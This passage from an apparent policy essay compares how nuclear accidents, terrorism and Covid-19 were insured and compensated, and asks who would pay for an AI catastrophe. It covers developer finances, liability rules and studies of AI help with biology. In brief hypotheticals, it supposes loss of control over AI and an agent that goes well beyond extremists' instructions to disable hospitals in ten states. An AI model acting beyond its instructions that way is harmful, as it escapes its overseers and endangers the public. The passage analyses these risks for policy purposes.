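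Trout expects most from the insurers' influence on safety. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that writes all the liability policies, sends engineers to inspect plants. It has no competitors, so an operator that dislikes its advice cannot switch to another insurer. The operators also have a mutual insurer, which requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that also inspects plants. The institute once warned a utility's board and the NRC about problems that managers had ignored, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

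The United States has had no nuclear accident as serious as Three Mile Island since 1979. Insurers may have helped prevent one, but the NRC tightened its rules over the same years, and the record cannot show how much each contributed. Trout does not claim that insurance can replace regulation.

The insurers' methods also depend on features of a reactor that AI systems may lack. A reactor stands in one place, where engineers can inspect its pumps and the authorities can mark off the surrounding area. An AI system can run as many copies in different countries, and once someone publishes or steals its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the developer no longer controls the copies. A reactor also has a licensed operator. An AI developer is easy to identify when it runs the model itself, but much harder to hold responsible for a version that strangers have altered. Price-Anderson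 covers sabotage and theft, so the precedent includes deliberate misuse, but it is unclear whether an insurer could inspect the people who might misuse a model.

A nuclear accident also reaches a point where officials can begin to count the loss. The Fukushima reactors were stable by the end of 2011, and although the clean-up will last for decades, the contaminated area has shrunk. Under the definition this comparison uses, loss of control over AI has no clear end. Victims might receive a first payment while the AI systems responsible were still causing damage, and nobody could estimate how large the next payment should be.

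One weakness of the shared layer, even for reactors, is that it assumes the other operators can pay after one of them has an accident. By May 2012, every reactor in Japan had stopped, and utilities that owed contributions to the fund were losing money on imported fuel. An AI disaster that led governments to shut down similar models, or customers to abandon them, would likewise cut the income of the companies meant to share the bill. There are also far fewer leading AI developers than the 95 reactors in the American scheme, so each would owe a larger share.

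Most importantly, Japan survived the accident with a government that could still tax, borrow and run courts in the rest of the country. The official cost of ¥23.4 trillion, spread over decades, is about 4 per cent of one year's GDP. Japan's survival was partly luck. In March 2011 the chairman of its Atomic Energy Commission drew up a worst case for the prime minister in which people might have had to leave areas up to 250 kilometres from the plant, far enough to include Tokyo.

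Trout proposes private insurance for catastrophes that insurers could still pay for and, in a separate paper, government coverage for larger ones. In the second paper, Trout acknowledges that governments are also judgment-proof when the risk is existential.

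## The federal reinsurance programme for terrorism

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) puts the insured losses at about $59 billion in 2024 dollars. Commercial policies at the time generally did not exclude terrorism, so insurers had to pay. Reinsurers, which insure insurance companies against their largest losses, paid about two-thirds of the total. Insurers and reinsurers then began to exclude terrorism from new policies. Lenders would not finance large buildings without terrorism cover, and construction projects stalled, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurance Industry Reps Back Reauthorization of Federal Terrorism Backstop* (2025). In November 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which made the federal government a reinsurer for terrorism.

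### Paying the bereaved

Eleven days after the attacks, a new law limited the airlines' liability to their insurance coverage and created the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund, which used federal money to pay injured survivors and the families of the dead. Families who accepted an award gave up the right to sue the airlines.

The lawyer Kenneth Feinberg ran the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund. He estimated what each victim would have earned, added $250,000 for pain and suffering and $100,000 for a spouse and for each dependant, and subtracted life insurance and similar benefits. The families of 2,880 people received an average of just over $2 million each. Awards ranged from $250,000 to $7.1 million, because a banker's lost earnings were far larger than a dishwasher's. Feinberg later concluded that every family should have received the same amount.

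In a 2004 study, the RAND Corporation calculated that compensation for the September 11 attacks had reached $38.1 billion. Insurers had paid 51 per cent of it, governments 42 per cent and charities the rest. The total has since grown, as Congress reopened the federal victim compensation fund in 2011 for people made ill by the dust and smoke. The fund will accept claims until 2090.

### How the programme works

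The Act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover in most kinds of commercial insurance, on much the same terms as the rest of the policy, but customers may decline it. The government charges insurers nothing in advance for the reinsurance.

After an attack, the Secretary of the Treasury decides whether to certify it as an act of terrorism, in consultation with the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. The Secretary cannot certify an event that causes less than $5 million of losses, and federal payments start only if the year's insured losses from certified acts pass $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 per cent of the premiums it earned the previous year on the kinds of insurance the programme covers. Above that, the government pays 80 per cent of the insurer's losses and the insurer pays the rest. Once the year's insured losses reach $100 billion,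 neither the government nor any insurer that has met its deductible pays for further losses.

The Treasury recovers money through surcharges on commercial insurance policies, including those of customers who declined terrorism cover. The amount it must recover depends on a benchmark, set at $58.7 billion for 2026, which is based on the average of all insurers' combined deductibles over three years. If insurers have paid less than the benchmark out of their own funds, the Treasury must collect the difference plus 40 per cent. It may also recover the rest of what it spent, but doesn't have to.

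Suppose an attack in 2026 causes $60 billion of insured losses, and the affected insurers earned $100 billion of premiums the year before. Their deductibles come to $20 billion. Of the other $40 billion, the government pays $32 billion and the insurers pay $8 billion. The insurers have paid $28 billion in total, which is $30.7 billion below the benchmark, so the Treasury must collect about $43 billion from businesses across the country. Over three years, that would add 4 or 5 per cent to commercial premiums, which came to $327 billion in 2025. The government would collect about $11 billion more than it paid out.

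Suppose insurers with $200 billion of premiums face $300 billion of insured losses. Their deductibles come to $40 billion, but only the first $100 billion of losses counts under the programme. The insurers pay their deductibles and a fifth of the next $60 billion, and the government pays the other $48 billion. Neither the insurers nor the government pays the remaining $200 billion.

| | $60 billion attack | $300 billion attack |
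|---|---|---|
| Insurers' deductibles | $20 billion | $40 billion |
| Insurers' share above the deductibles | $8 billion | $12 billion |
| Federal payment | $32 billion | $48 billion |
| Insured losses nobody pays | none | $200 billion |
| Surcharges the Treasury must collect | $43 billion | $9.4 billion |

In the larger attack, policyholders would bear most of the insured loss. The Treasury would divide the $100 billion among them, so on average they would collect a third of their insured losses. A company that lost a building insured for $90 million would get about $30 million. The Treasury must notify Congress when it expects losses to exceed the cap. Any further help would require a new law, as it would after a nuclear accident that exceeded the Price-Anderson limit.

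Some of the unpaid claims would come from injured workers and the families of those killed. Almost every state requires employers to insure their workers against injury, and these policies have no upper limit and cannot exclude terrorism. *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* (Sartain, 2025) gives modelled losses for this type of insurance alone of $209 billion from an anthrax attack on New York and $297 billion from a nuclear detonation there. The model assumes that every employer is insured. Michelle Sartain runs the US business of Marsh, an insurance broker that sells terrorism cover.

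The programme would do much less outside the workplace after a biological attack. It covers commercial policies, so a family that lost a child or a retired parent would usually have no claim under it. Property insurers can also exclude biological and nuclear damage from terrorism cover if they exclude it from the rest of the policy. Congress would probably have to set up another compensation fund for the families of most of the dead.

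The federal share has also shrunk as premiums have grown. If an attack hit every insurer in the country hard enough to use up its deductible, the deductibles would total about $65 billion. The government would then pay at most $28 billion of the first $100 billion of losses.

### A programme that has never paid

The programme has never paid a claim because the Treasury has never certified an act of terrorism. It did not certify the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, and Lawfare's *A Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop Is Premature* notes that an association of corporate risk managers complained about the resulting uncertainty. Nobody knows how quickly the Treasury would certify a large attack or how smoothly it could collect the surcharges.

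Evidence from the insurance market suggests that the programme works. The U.S. Treasury finds that terrorism cover remains generally available and affordable, although the share of customers buying it has fallen somewhat. From 2003 to 2025 insurers earned about $64.1 billion in premiums for terrorism cover, between 1 and 2 per cent of their total premiums in the same kinds of insurance. But insurers might have returned to the market without the programme as memories of the 2001 attacks faded.

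Many insurers had written policies that would exclude terrorism if Congress failed to renew the programme, which suggests that they were unwilling to carry the risk alone. The programme expired for 12 days at the end of 2014, and some of those exclusions took effect, according to a trade association quoted in Insurance Journal that was lobbying for renewal.

RAND estimated in 2014 that for attacks causing up to about $50 billion of losses, the government would spend more without the programme than with it, because uninsured victims would need more disaster aid. The estimate depends on how much aid Congress would approve. It is consistent with the first example above, in which the surcharges more than repay the Treasury.

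The programme does less to prevent attacks than to keep insurance available. Schernberg (2026), in *Addressing Growing Protection Gaps through Better Public-Private Insurance Programmes*, compared 14 public-private schemes for the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body. She credits the American programme with restoring cover after insurers withdrew, but finds that too many such schemes share losses while doing little to reduce them. Under the American rules, a company that has invested in security pays the surcharge like everyone else. Insurers can still charge riskier customers more, and they have a reason to, because they bear losses up to a deductible.

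The Act expires on 31 December 2027, and both chambers of Congress have voted to extend it by seven years. The House of Representatives passed its bill by 373 to 15 on 29 June 2026. That bill would raise the minimum loss for certification to $10 million from 2029 and require the Treasury to announce within 30 days that it has begun considering an event, according to Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism*. The Senate passed its bill without opposition on 28 September, as Hemenway (2026) reports in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*. The bills differ on key thresholds, so the two chambers still have to agree on one text.

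### Estimating attacks that have not happened

Since 2017 the Treasury has required all but the smallest insurers to report each year on their terrorism cover. In this data call, the Treasury also describes an imaginary attack and asks each insurer how much it would have to pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud-computing provider. Insurers estimate their property, injury and business losses, then calculate how much of the total they and the government would each pay.

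Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. Military planners and research institutes already run war games about AI, but these do not produce systematic loss estimates. Insurers have the staff and routines to make such estimates, and the terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. Carpenter and colleagues think even rough figures would help, because working through a disaster in detail prompts people to think about how to prevent it.

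Carpenter and colleagues concede that an AI catastrophe might be global and set off others, which makes it much harder to model than a single attack. In the 2026 scenario, insurers are told that the cloud service will be back within a week. An estimate for loss of control would need a similar assumption about when the damage stops, and the result would depend mostly on that assumption. Carpenter and colleagues also point out that terrorism seemed uninsurable in the autumn of 2001 and now has a thriving insurance market. But federal reinsurance supports that market, and insurers have not yet been able to check their estimates against a certified attack.

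### A backstop for cyberattacks

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, wants Congress to create a separate federal reinsurance programme for cyber losses. FDD's *How a Government Reinsurance Program Can Accelerate Maturation of the Cyber Insurance Market* (2025) argues that insurers cannot spread this risk the way they spread storm risk. Three operating systems run most of the world's desktop and laptop computers, and three companies dominate cloud computing, so one flaw could lead an insurer's customers everywhere to file claims at once. Reinsurers face the same correlated loss. FDD's *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), a submission to the Treasury, adds that AI models that find software flaws make such an event more likely.

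Under FDD's plan, federal help would start when losses across the industry passed a threshold. No one would have to certify an attack as terrorism, because most cyberattacks are not terrorism. The government would pay most of the losses above a set amount, up to a cap, and recover the money through surcharges. Insurers would have to share anonymised data about attacks, and the scheme would exclude acts of war.

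FDD illustrates the need by comparing an official estimate that malicious cyber activity cost the US economy $57 billion to $109 billion in 2016 with insurance claims of about $3 billion in 2023. Much of that gap exists because companies do not buy cover, and many of the losses are too small to qualify for a catastrophe scheme. The scheme would narrow the gap only if cheaper reinsurance lowered premiums enough to attract new customers. FDD expects this to happen at virtually no cost to taxpayers. The surcharges might well repay the Treasury, but the public would still carry the risk in the meantime without charging for it.

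Lawfare argues that a federal scheme for cyber insurance is premature. Britain insured merchant ships during the First World War because trade would otherwise have stopped, and Congress created the terrorism programme in 2002 because developers had stopped building. By contrast, no retailer is closing its website because it has too little cyber cover. A federal scheme would therefore mainly make insurance cheaper and relieve the few reinsurers that hold most of the risk.

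That is a good reason not to subsidise cyber insurance today, but a weaker one for having no plan, because terrorism cover disappeared soon after one catastrophe in 2001 and Congress took 14 months to replace it. Schernberg thinks private insurers lack the capacity to cover the most extreme cyber losses and that a state scheme could help, but she warns that one would be very hard to design because nobody knows how large those losses could be.

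Cyber policies already fall under the terrorism programme if the attack counts as terrorism. In March 2026 the U.S. Treasury requested public comment for its *2026 Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program*. It asked what problems cyber losses raise for terrorism insurance, what changes would encourage companies to buy cyber cover, and how much private reinsurance is available. In June the Treasury concluded that the programme can respond to a cyberattack certified as terrorism, but that the variety of ways in which cyber losses arise complicates its use. It did not recommend a separate cyber scheme in its main conclusions.

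### Could the Treasury certify an attack by AI?

To certify an event, the Secretary must find that it was a violent or dangerous act that caused damage in the United States, and that "an individual or individuals" committed it as part of an effort to coerce the American public or government.

Terrorists who used AI to design a pathogen or disable a power grid would meet this test as easily as terrorists who used a truck bomb. The Secretary would still have to establish who they were, or at least what they wanted, which could take months after an anonymous attack. Criminals who used AI to extort money from hospitals would probably fail the test, because they want payment and are not trying to coerce the public or the government. So would someone who released a pathogen only to kill people, however many died.

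Damage that an AI agent caused without any human intending it would almost certainly fall outside the Act. American courts generally read "individual" to mean a human being. The Supreme Court did so in a 2012 torture case, and a federal appeals court relied on that decision in 2022 when it ruled that an AI system cannot be an inventor under patent law. Even if an agent threatened a government, no individual would have committed the act. A developer who had carelessly released the agent would not have been trying to coerce anyone.

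A harder case falls between these two. Suppose extremists instruct an agent to shut down one city's water supply until the government meets their demands, and the agent goes on to disable hospitals in ten states. The Secretary could reasonably treat all of this as part of the extremists' effort to coerce the government. The Act makes the Secretary's decision final and bars the courts from reviewing it. A Secretary who wanted to help could therefore also stretch the definition, but insurers could not count on that when setting prices.

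Without certification, insurers would still have to pay for any damage their ordinary policies covered, but they would get no federal help, and a large enough loss would bankrupt some of them. FDD's proposed trigger depends only on the size of the industry's losses, so it would avoid the question of intent. But a reinsurer pays only for losses that the original policies cover, and some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies.

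## Covid-19 and the limits of compensation for mass deaths

When Covid-19 spread in early 2020, many business insurance policies already excluded epidemics, and most others paid for lost income only if something had damaged the premises. An American insurers' association estimated that covering small firms' lost income would cost between $255 billion and $431 billion a month. The whole industry held about $800 billion to pay claims of every kind. A bill in Congress to copy the terrorism programme for pandemics did not pass, so the government paid directly, mostly through schemes it designed that spring. Other governments did the same. Governments replaced much of the income people lost, but offered far less to the families of the dead.

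### What governments paid for

By autumn 2021, governments had announced $16.9 trillion of spending, tax relief, loans and guarantees, according to Lizarazo, Piazza and colleagues (2021) in the IMF's *Fiscal Monitor*. That is about a fifth of a year's world output. The IMF's *Database of Country Fiscal Measures in Response to the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) lists the measures by country. Canada spent C$110.5 billion on wage subsidies and other job protection, and C$120.2 billion on benefits for people who had lost work. Japan gave every resident ¥100,000 and paid up to ¥2 million to each small firm it helped. Germany created a €600 billion fund to buy shares in struggling companies, lend to them and guarantee their debts.

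*Tracking the $9 Trillion Global Fiscal Support to Fight COVID-19* (Battersby, Ture and Lam, 2020) points out that loans and share purchases affect a government's finances at once, while guarantees do not. Italy announced guarantees of up to €579 billion, about 35 per cent of its GDP, but by late 2021 it had signed contracts for only about a quarter of the €579 billion.

In the United States, the Paycheck Protection Program lent small firms about $800 billion and later forgave most of the loans. The economist David Autor and colleagues estimated that only 23 to 34 per cent of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. Most of the rest went to the firms' owners, creditors and suppliers. Even so, the American poverty rate fell from about 12 per cent in 2019 to about 8 per cent in 2021 by the Census Bureau's broader measure, which counts government benefits.

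Governments borrowed most of the money. In 2020 gross public debt rose from 83.6 to 98.6 per cent of GDP worldwide and from 108.5 to 133.9 per cent of GDP in the United States, partly because GDP fell. *Global Debt Reaches a Record $226 Trillion* (Gaspar, Medas and Perrelli, 2021) describes the rise in total public and private debt as the largest in one year since the Second World War. In 2021 world public debt fell by 4 percentage points of GDP, the biggest drop in decades, according to *Riding the Global Debt Rollercoaster* (Gaspar, Medas and Perrelli, 2022).

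Central banks made government borrowing cheaper by creating money and buying government bonds from investors. Their purchases raised bond prices, which lowered the interest rate governments paid on new debt. The Federal Reserve's assets grew from about $4.2 trillion in February 2020 to almost $9 trillion two years later. American inflation reached 9.1 per cent in June 2022. Economists disagree about how much of that came from the extra money and how much from disrupted supply chains and higher energy prices. To the extent that the money caused it, people with cash savings and fixed incomes helped pay for the government's pandemic spending, because their money bought less.

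Poor countries could not borrow on this scale. Between 2019 and 2020, budget deficits grew from 3.0 to 10.8 per cent of GDP in advanced economies, but only from 3.9 to 5.2 per cent in low-income ones. Lizarazo and colleagues expected the pandemic to leave 65 to 75 million more people in poverty than earlier trends implied.

### What they could not restore

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number predicted from past trends. These include people who died because hospitals were full as well as those the virus killed. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) estimates 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, compared with 7.0 million reported Covid-19 deaths. The worst year was 2021, with 10.4 million excess deaths. The estimates depend heavily on models because countries report a cause for only about a third of the world's deaths.

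Many of the dead were old, but they still lost years of life. In *Global health progress has stagnated, putting countless lives at risk, WHO warns*, Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, gives an earlier estimate of 14.9 million excess deaths and 336.8 million lost years of life in 2020 and 2021, or about 23 years per death.

Some survivors developed long Covid, which can involve months of exhaustion, breathlessness and trouble concentrating. In a 2022 government survey, 3.4 per cent of American adults said they had it at the time. A disability pension can replace their wages, but no treatment reliably restores their health.

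Children lost schooling. Average mathematics scores in rich countries fell between 2018 and 2022 by the equivalent of about three-quarters of a school year in the OECD's international tests, although some countries' scores were already falling. Congress gave American schools about $190 billion, or nearly $4,000 per pupil. Thomas Kane, Sean Reardon and colleagues estimated in 2024 that each $1,000 per pupil recovered about 3 per cent of a school year in mathematics. On that estimate, the money recovered about a tenth of a school year, out of the roughly half a year that the average American pupil had lost.

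### A $16 trillion estimate

In October 2020 the Harvard economists Cutler and Summers (2020) estimated in *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* that all these losses would total $16.1 trillion for the United States, or about 90 per cent of a year's GDP. They assumed that the country would largely contain the virus by the autumn of 2021. The *Appendix to “The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus”* (2020) sets out the calculation.

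| Loss | Cost | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Output | $7.6 trillion | fall in the official GDP forecast for 2020–30 |
| Early deaths | $4.4 trillion | 625,000 deaths at $7 million each |
| Lasting illness | $2.6 trillion | a third of 3.2 million survivors of severe illness, each losing 35 per cent of $7 million |
| Anxiety and depression | $1.6 trillion | 79 million more adults affected for a year, at $20,000 each |

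Lost output made up 47 per cent of the total, and death and illness the other 53 per cent. Output then recovered much faster than forecasters had expected. By 2022 GDP was within about 1 per cent of its pre-pandemic projection, whereas the forecast Cutler and Summers used had put it 5 per cent below. But more people died than forecast. The United States reported over 1.1 million Covid-19 deaths by mid-2023, which at $7 million each comes to $7.7 trillion. On these numbers, money could replace well under half of the loss.

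Treating the sick cost little by comparison. In simulations described in Fortune (2023), direct health spending ranged from $20 billion in a scenario with 65,000 American deaths to $365 billion in one with about 2 million.

### Putting a price on 10 million deaths

Cutler and Summers's $7 million was a deliberately low estimate of what economists call the value of a statistical life. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, gives an example in which each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to reduce their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. On average, one fewer of them would die, and together they would pay $10 million, which is the value of a statistical life in this example. The agency stresses that this figure does not put a price on preventing the certain death of a particular person.

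American regulators use the value of a statistical life to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, and the figure varies by agency. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because prices and incomes have risen. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the health department's central figure as $14.1 million.

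The average award to families after 11 September 2001 was just over $2 million, or about $3.6 million in 2025 prices. The table shows deaths multiplied by the health department's figure and, separately, by this award. It compares the results with a 2025 GDP of about $31 trillion and a federal debt of about $38.5 trillion.

| American deaths | Total at $14.1 million each | Total at $3.6 million each |
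|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $1.4 trillion (5% of GDP, 4% of debt) | $0.36 trillion (1% of GDP, 1% of debt) |
| 1 million | $14.1 trillion (45% of GDP, 37% of debt) | $3.6 trillion (12% of GDP, 9% of debt) |
| 10 million | $141 trillion (455% of GDP, 366% of debt) | $36 trillion (116% of GDP, 94% of debt) |

If the government could borrow another 25 per cent of GDP for compensation, about as much as American public debt rose in 2020, it could cover roughly 550,000 deaths at the higher compensation figure or 2.2 million at the lower one. Borrowing a whole year's GDP would raise those limits to about 2.2 million and 8.6 million deaths. In a real pandemic, the government would also need to borrow for wage support and business loans, which would leave less for compensation.

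The higher figure measures what people will pay to reduce a small risk, not what a government owes survivors, and it stops making sense when the risk is large. If 10 million of 342 million Americans were going to die, each would face a risk of about 3 per cent. At $14.1 million per statistical life, each person would pay about $410,000 to remove that risk, but that is more than four times the country's output per head, and few people could pay it.

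The value of a statistical life is uncertain even for small risks. White House guidance from 2003 cites studies with values from $1 million to $10 million and does not pick one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*. In January 2026 the EPA cited uncertainty when it stopped putting a dollar value on some of the health effects of ozone and fine particles. The agency's calculations then treat these effects as worth zero, as The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026) notes.

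The September 11 award is closer to what a state might pay, but it was generous partly because many of the dead had been well-paid workers. For a retired person with no dependants, the same formula would have given little more than the minimum of $250,000. Congress created no such fund for Covid-19 deaths. The federal government offered families up to $9,000 towards each funeral, or at most $9 billion for a million deaths. Congress decides how much to pay bereaved families, and a state with that power can always avoid running out of money by paying less.

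Even at the lower figure, compensation would lose much of its meaning after 10 million deaths, because the 332 million survivors would have to pay $36 trillion, or about $110,000 each. Many of them would be bereaved, so the government would largely be taxing grieving families to pay other grieving families. After 11 September, by contrast, almost none of the taxpayers who paid for the fund had lost anyone in the attacks.

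### Reserves that money cannot replace at once

Some measures did reduce the number of deaths, but most had to be in place before the pandemic, and the most important, vaccines, took almost a year to produce.

In early 2020 the American national stockpile held about 1 per cent of the respirator masks that officials thought a severe year-long pandemic would need. The government had distributed tens of millions during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never replaced most of them. As Covid-19 spread, hospitals and state governors bid against one another for the world's supply. Buyers could get masks by outbidding others, but the total supply rose only as factories added machines.

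Hospital capacity is even slower to build because it depends on trained people. In spring 2020 Britain took nine days to turn a London conference centre into a hospital with room for up to 4,000 beds. It treated only 54 patients in the first wave, partly because there were too few intensive-care nurses to staff it. A government can immediately pay existing nurses to work overtime, but training new ones takes years.

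Surveillance means finding infections early enough to interrupt their spread. After an outbreak of another coronavirus in 2015, South Korea changed its law so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency. By late February 2020 it was testing thousands of people a day, while American laboratories were still waiting for replacements for faulty official test kits. By the end of 2021 South Korea had reported about 5,600 deaths, less than a twentieth as many per person as the United States. Mask-wearing and border controls also contributed. *Economic Consequences of the COVID-19 Outbreak* argues that the world had invested too little in preparedness despite ample warning of what an epidemic could cost, and that poorer countries most needed better laboratories and surveillance.

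Testing could prevent losses much larger than its cost. Cutler and Summers considered 100,000 tests costing $6 million, 5,000 of them positive. Some of those people would no longer be infectious and others would ignore advice to isolate, but isolating the rest would prevent about 2,750 infections. That would avoid about 14 deaths and 33 severe illnesses, a benefit valued at $176 million, or roughly 30 times the cost. The return depends on one test in 20 being positive, so it would be lower where the virus was rarer. A national programme would have cost about $100 billion, less than 1 per cent of their estimated total loss.

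Vaccines were the one major reserve that countries created during the pandemic. Britain authorised the first fully tested one in December 2020, about eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. By then countries had reported nearly 1.5 million deaths. The US government saved time by paying companies to build production lines before they knew whether their vaccines worked, so that doses were ready when the trials ended. But the companies also relied on years of research into related viruses and messenger RNA vaccines, which no emergency budget could have completed within 2020.

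Estimates of how many lives Covid-19 vaccines saved vary widely. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London calculated that the vaccines prevented 14.4 million Covid-19 deaths in their first year of use, or 19.8 million when measured by excess deaths. John Ioannidis and colleagues later estimated about 2.5 million through 2024, assuming that the virus was much less deadly and the vaccines much less effective. Even at the lowest estimate, vaccination was excellent value for money. In April 2021 the IMF expected faster vaccination to bring advanced economies over $1 trillion of extra tax revenue by 2025 (Lawder 2021).

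Poorer countries still had to wait for doses. COVAX, an international scheme to supply them, planned to deliver about 2 billion doses in 2021 but delivered roughly half. Rich countries had bought much of the early supply, and India restricted exports when its own epidemic worsened. More money at the start would have moved COVAX ahead of some other buyers, but there still would not have been enough doses for everyone in spring 2021.

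Payments slowed the virus by letting people afford to stay at home. Stefan Pichler, Katherine Wen and Nicolas Ziebarth compared American states before and after a 2020 federal law introduced emergency sick pay. They estimated that the law prevented about 400 reported cases per state per day in states where workers previously had no right to sick pay. Financial support can therefore reduce physical harm, provided people know how to avoid infection.

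### A pandemic caused with AI help

A pathogen released in an attack would strain hospitals, laboratories and vaccine makers as much as a natural one, and possibly more, because attackers might choose a disease with no vaccine or release it in several cities at once. AI could make such an attack more likely by giving more people the skills to carry it out.

The best direct test so far is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together represented the skills needed to work with viruses. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due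 to chance.

The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 (meaning AI reduced success) to 2.62. Few people in either group finished, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. It also tested models from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a similar trial with the much stronger models of 2026.

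Developers' own reports are more worrying. In its February 2026 system card, or safety report, for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI treated the model as "High" capability in biology, the level at which it might meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI applied the same label to its other recent models and restricted them accordingly. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

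The companies wrote these assessments themselves, and most of them test whether models can answer questions or plan work, which is easier than doing the work in a laboratory. But Hong and colleagues studied novices, so their result offers little reassurance about trained biologists. The evidence suggests that AI has so far helped people with skills and equipment more than people with neither.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts how likely people were to cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent a year, or 1.5 per cent if AI could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems. Strong safeguards on AI models and tighter screening of orders for synthetic DNA would lower the risk to about 0.4 per cent. These are guesses about an event with almost no precedent. The value of a statistical life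 is meant for valuing reductions in risk like this one, though no sum could compensate the people who died. At $14.1 million per death, cutting the yearly chance of 100,000 deaths from 1.5 to 0.4 per cent is worth about $15.5 billion a year.

If an attack happened, a state that still functioned could absorb much of the financial harm. It could pay wages while businesses were closed, lend to solvent firms, cover hospital bills and support widows and orphans, as governments did in 2020 and 2021. It could also order vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. But the people affected would still bear the deaths, the lasting illness and most of the lost schooling.

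How well the state could compensate people would depend on who died and who was afraid to go to work. Covid-19 killed roughly 0.3 per cent of Americans, most of them past working age, and power stations, farms and tax offices kept running. A disease that killed 3 per cent, including many workers, could keep nurses, lorry drivers and electricity engineers at home to protect their families. The government could still credit everybody's bank account, but with less food and fuel to buy, much of the extra money would just raise prices.

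People would also have to decide when it was safe to go out again. In 1933, a government promise was enough to bring depositors back to the banks. After the deliberate release of a pathogen, people would want to know that the authorities had caught the attackers and that a second one was not on its way, and the Treasury could not guarantee either.

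## Who would pay for an AI catastrophe today

Congress has decided who pays first when a reactor melts down or terrorists destroy an office tower, but not when an AI system causes a catastrophe. If an AI system helped someone start an epidemic, or shut down hospitals in ten states, the victims would have to sue the company that developed it or the business that used it. They could collect only from those companies' assets and insurance, and after that they would depend on Congress. A public argument in November 2025 about a federal backstop for AI was mostly about the companies' lenders and barely touched on such victims.

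### What a developer could pay

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed a prospectus on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. The prospectus gives an unusually clear view of an AI developer's finances. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi puts the company's money on hand at $131 billion, about eight times what all American reactor operators and their insurers would owe after a nuclear accident.

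Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 on revenue of $16.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Little of the loss was cash leaving the company. Investors had bought notes that convert into shares, and as the shares rose in value, Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss.

Victims would have to share the $131 billion with Anthropic's computing suppliers. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, thezvi estimates, including at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that investors are expected to value the company at over $1 trillion, but a developer whose models had just caused a catastrophe could hardly raise money at that valuation.

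Suppose a developer with $130 billion in cash and no other assets it can sell causes $500 billion of harm. It goes bankrupt, and its suppliers claim another $150 billion for broken contracts. American bankruptcy courts generally rank injured people equally with other creditors who have no collateral, so each creditor recovers 20 per cent of its claim and the victims get $100 billion. The developer is judgment-proof beyond its $130 billion, meaning it has nothing more to pay with, so its owners lose no more from $5 trillion of harm than from $500 billion.

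Victims would have to win in court before collecting anything. Companies are generally liable only if they knew or should have known about a danger, so a developer that had tested its model carefully might owe nothing for an attack that nobody foresaw. A few very dangerous activities, such as storing toxic chemicals, carry strict liability, which means the company pays however careful it was. DT Next's *Product liability*, a reprinted New York Times editorial, compares this to the liability of a tiger's owner, who pays if the tiger bites a neighbour, no matter how well trained it was.

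American courts have not settled which rule applies to AI. DT Next describes a pending case in which a widow is suing OpenAI over her husband's death in a shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT helped the suspect plan it. Victims of mass-casualty misuse would also have to persuade a court that the developer shares the blame for what a human killer did.

Businesses that use AI have less recourse. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and other developers offer similar terms, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. A hospital that paid $2 million a year for a system that misdiagnosed thousands of patients could generally recover at most $2 million. The patients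 never signed the contract, so they could still try to sue the developer directly.

### How little insurance there is

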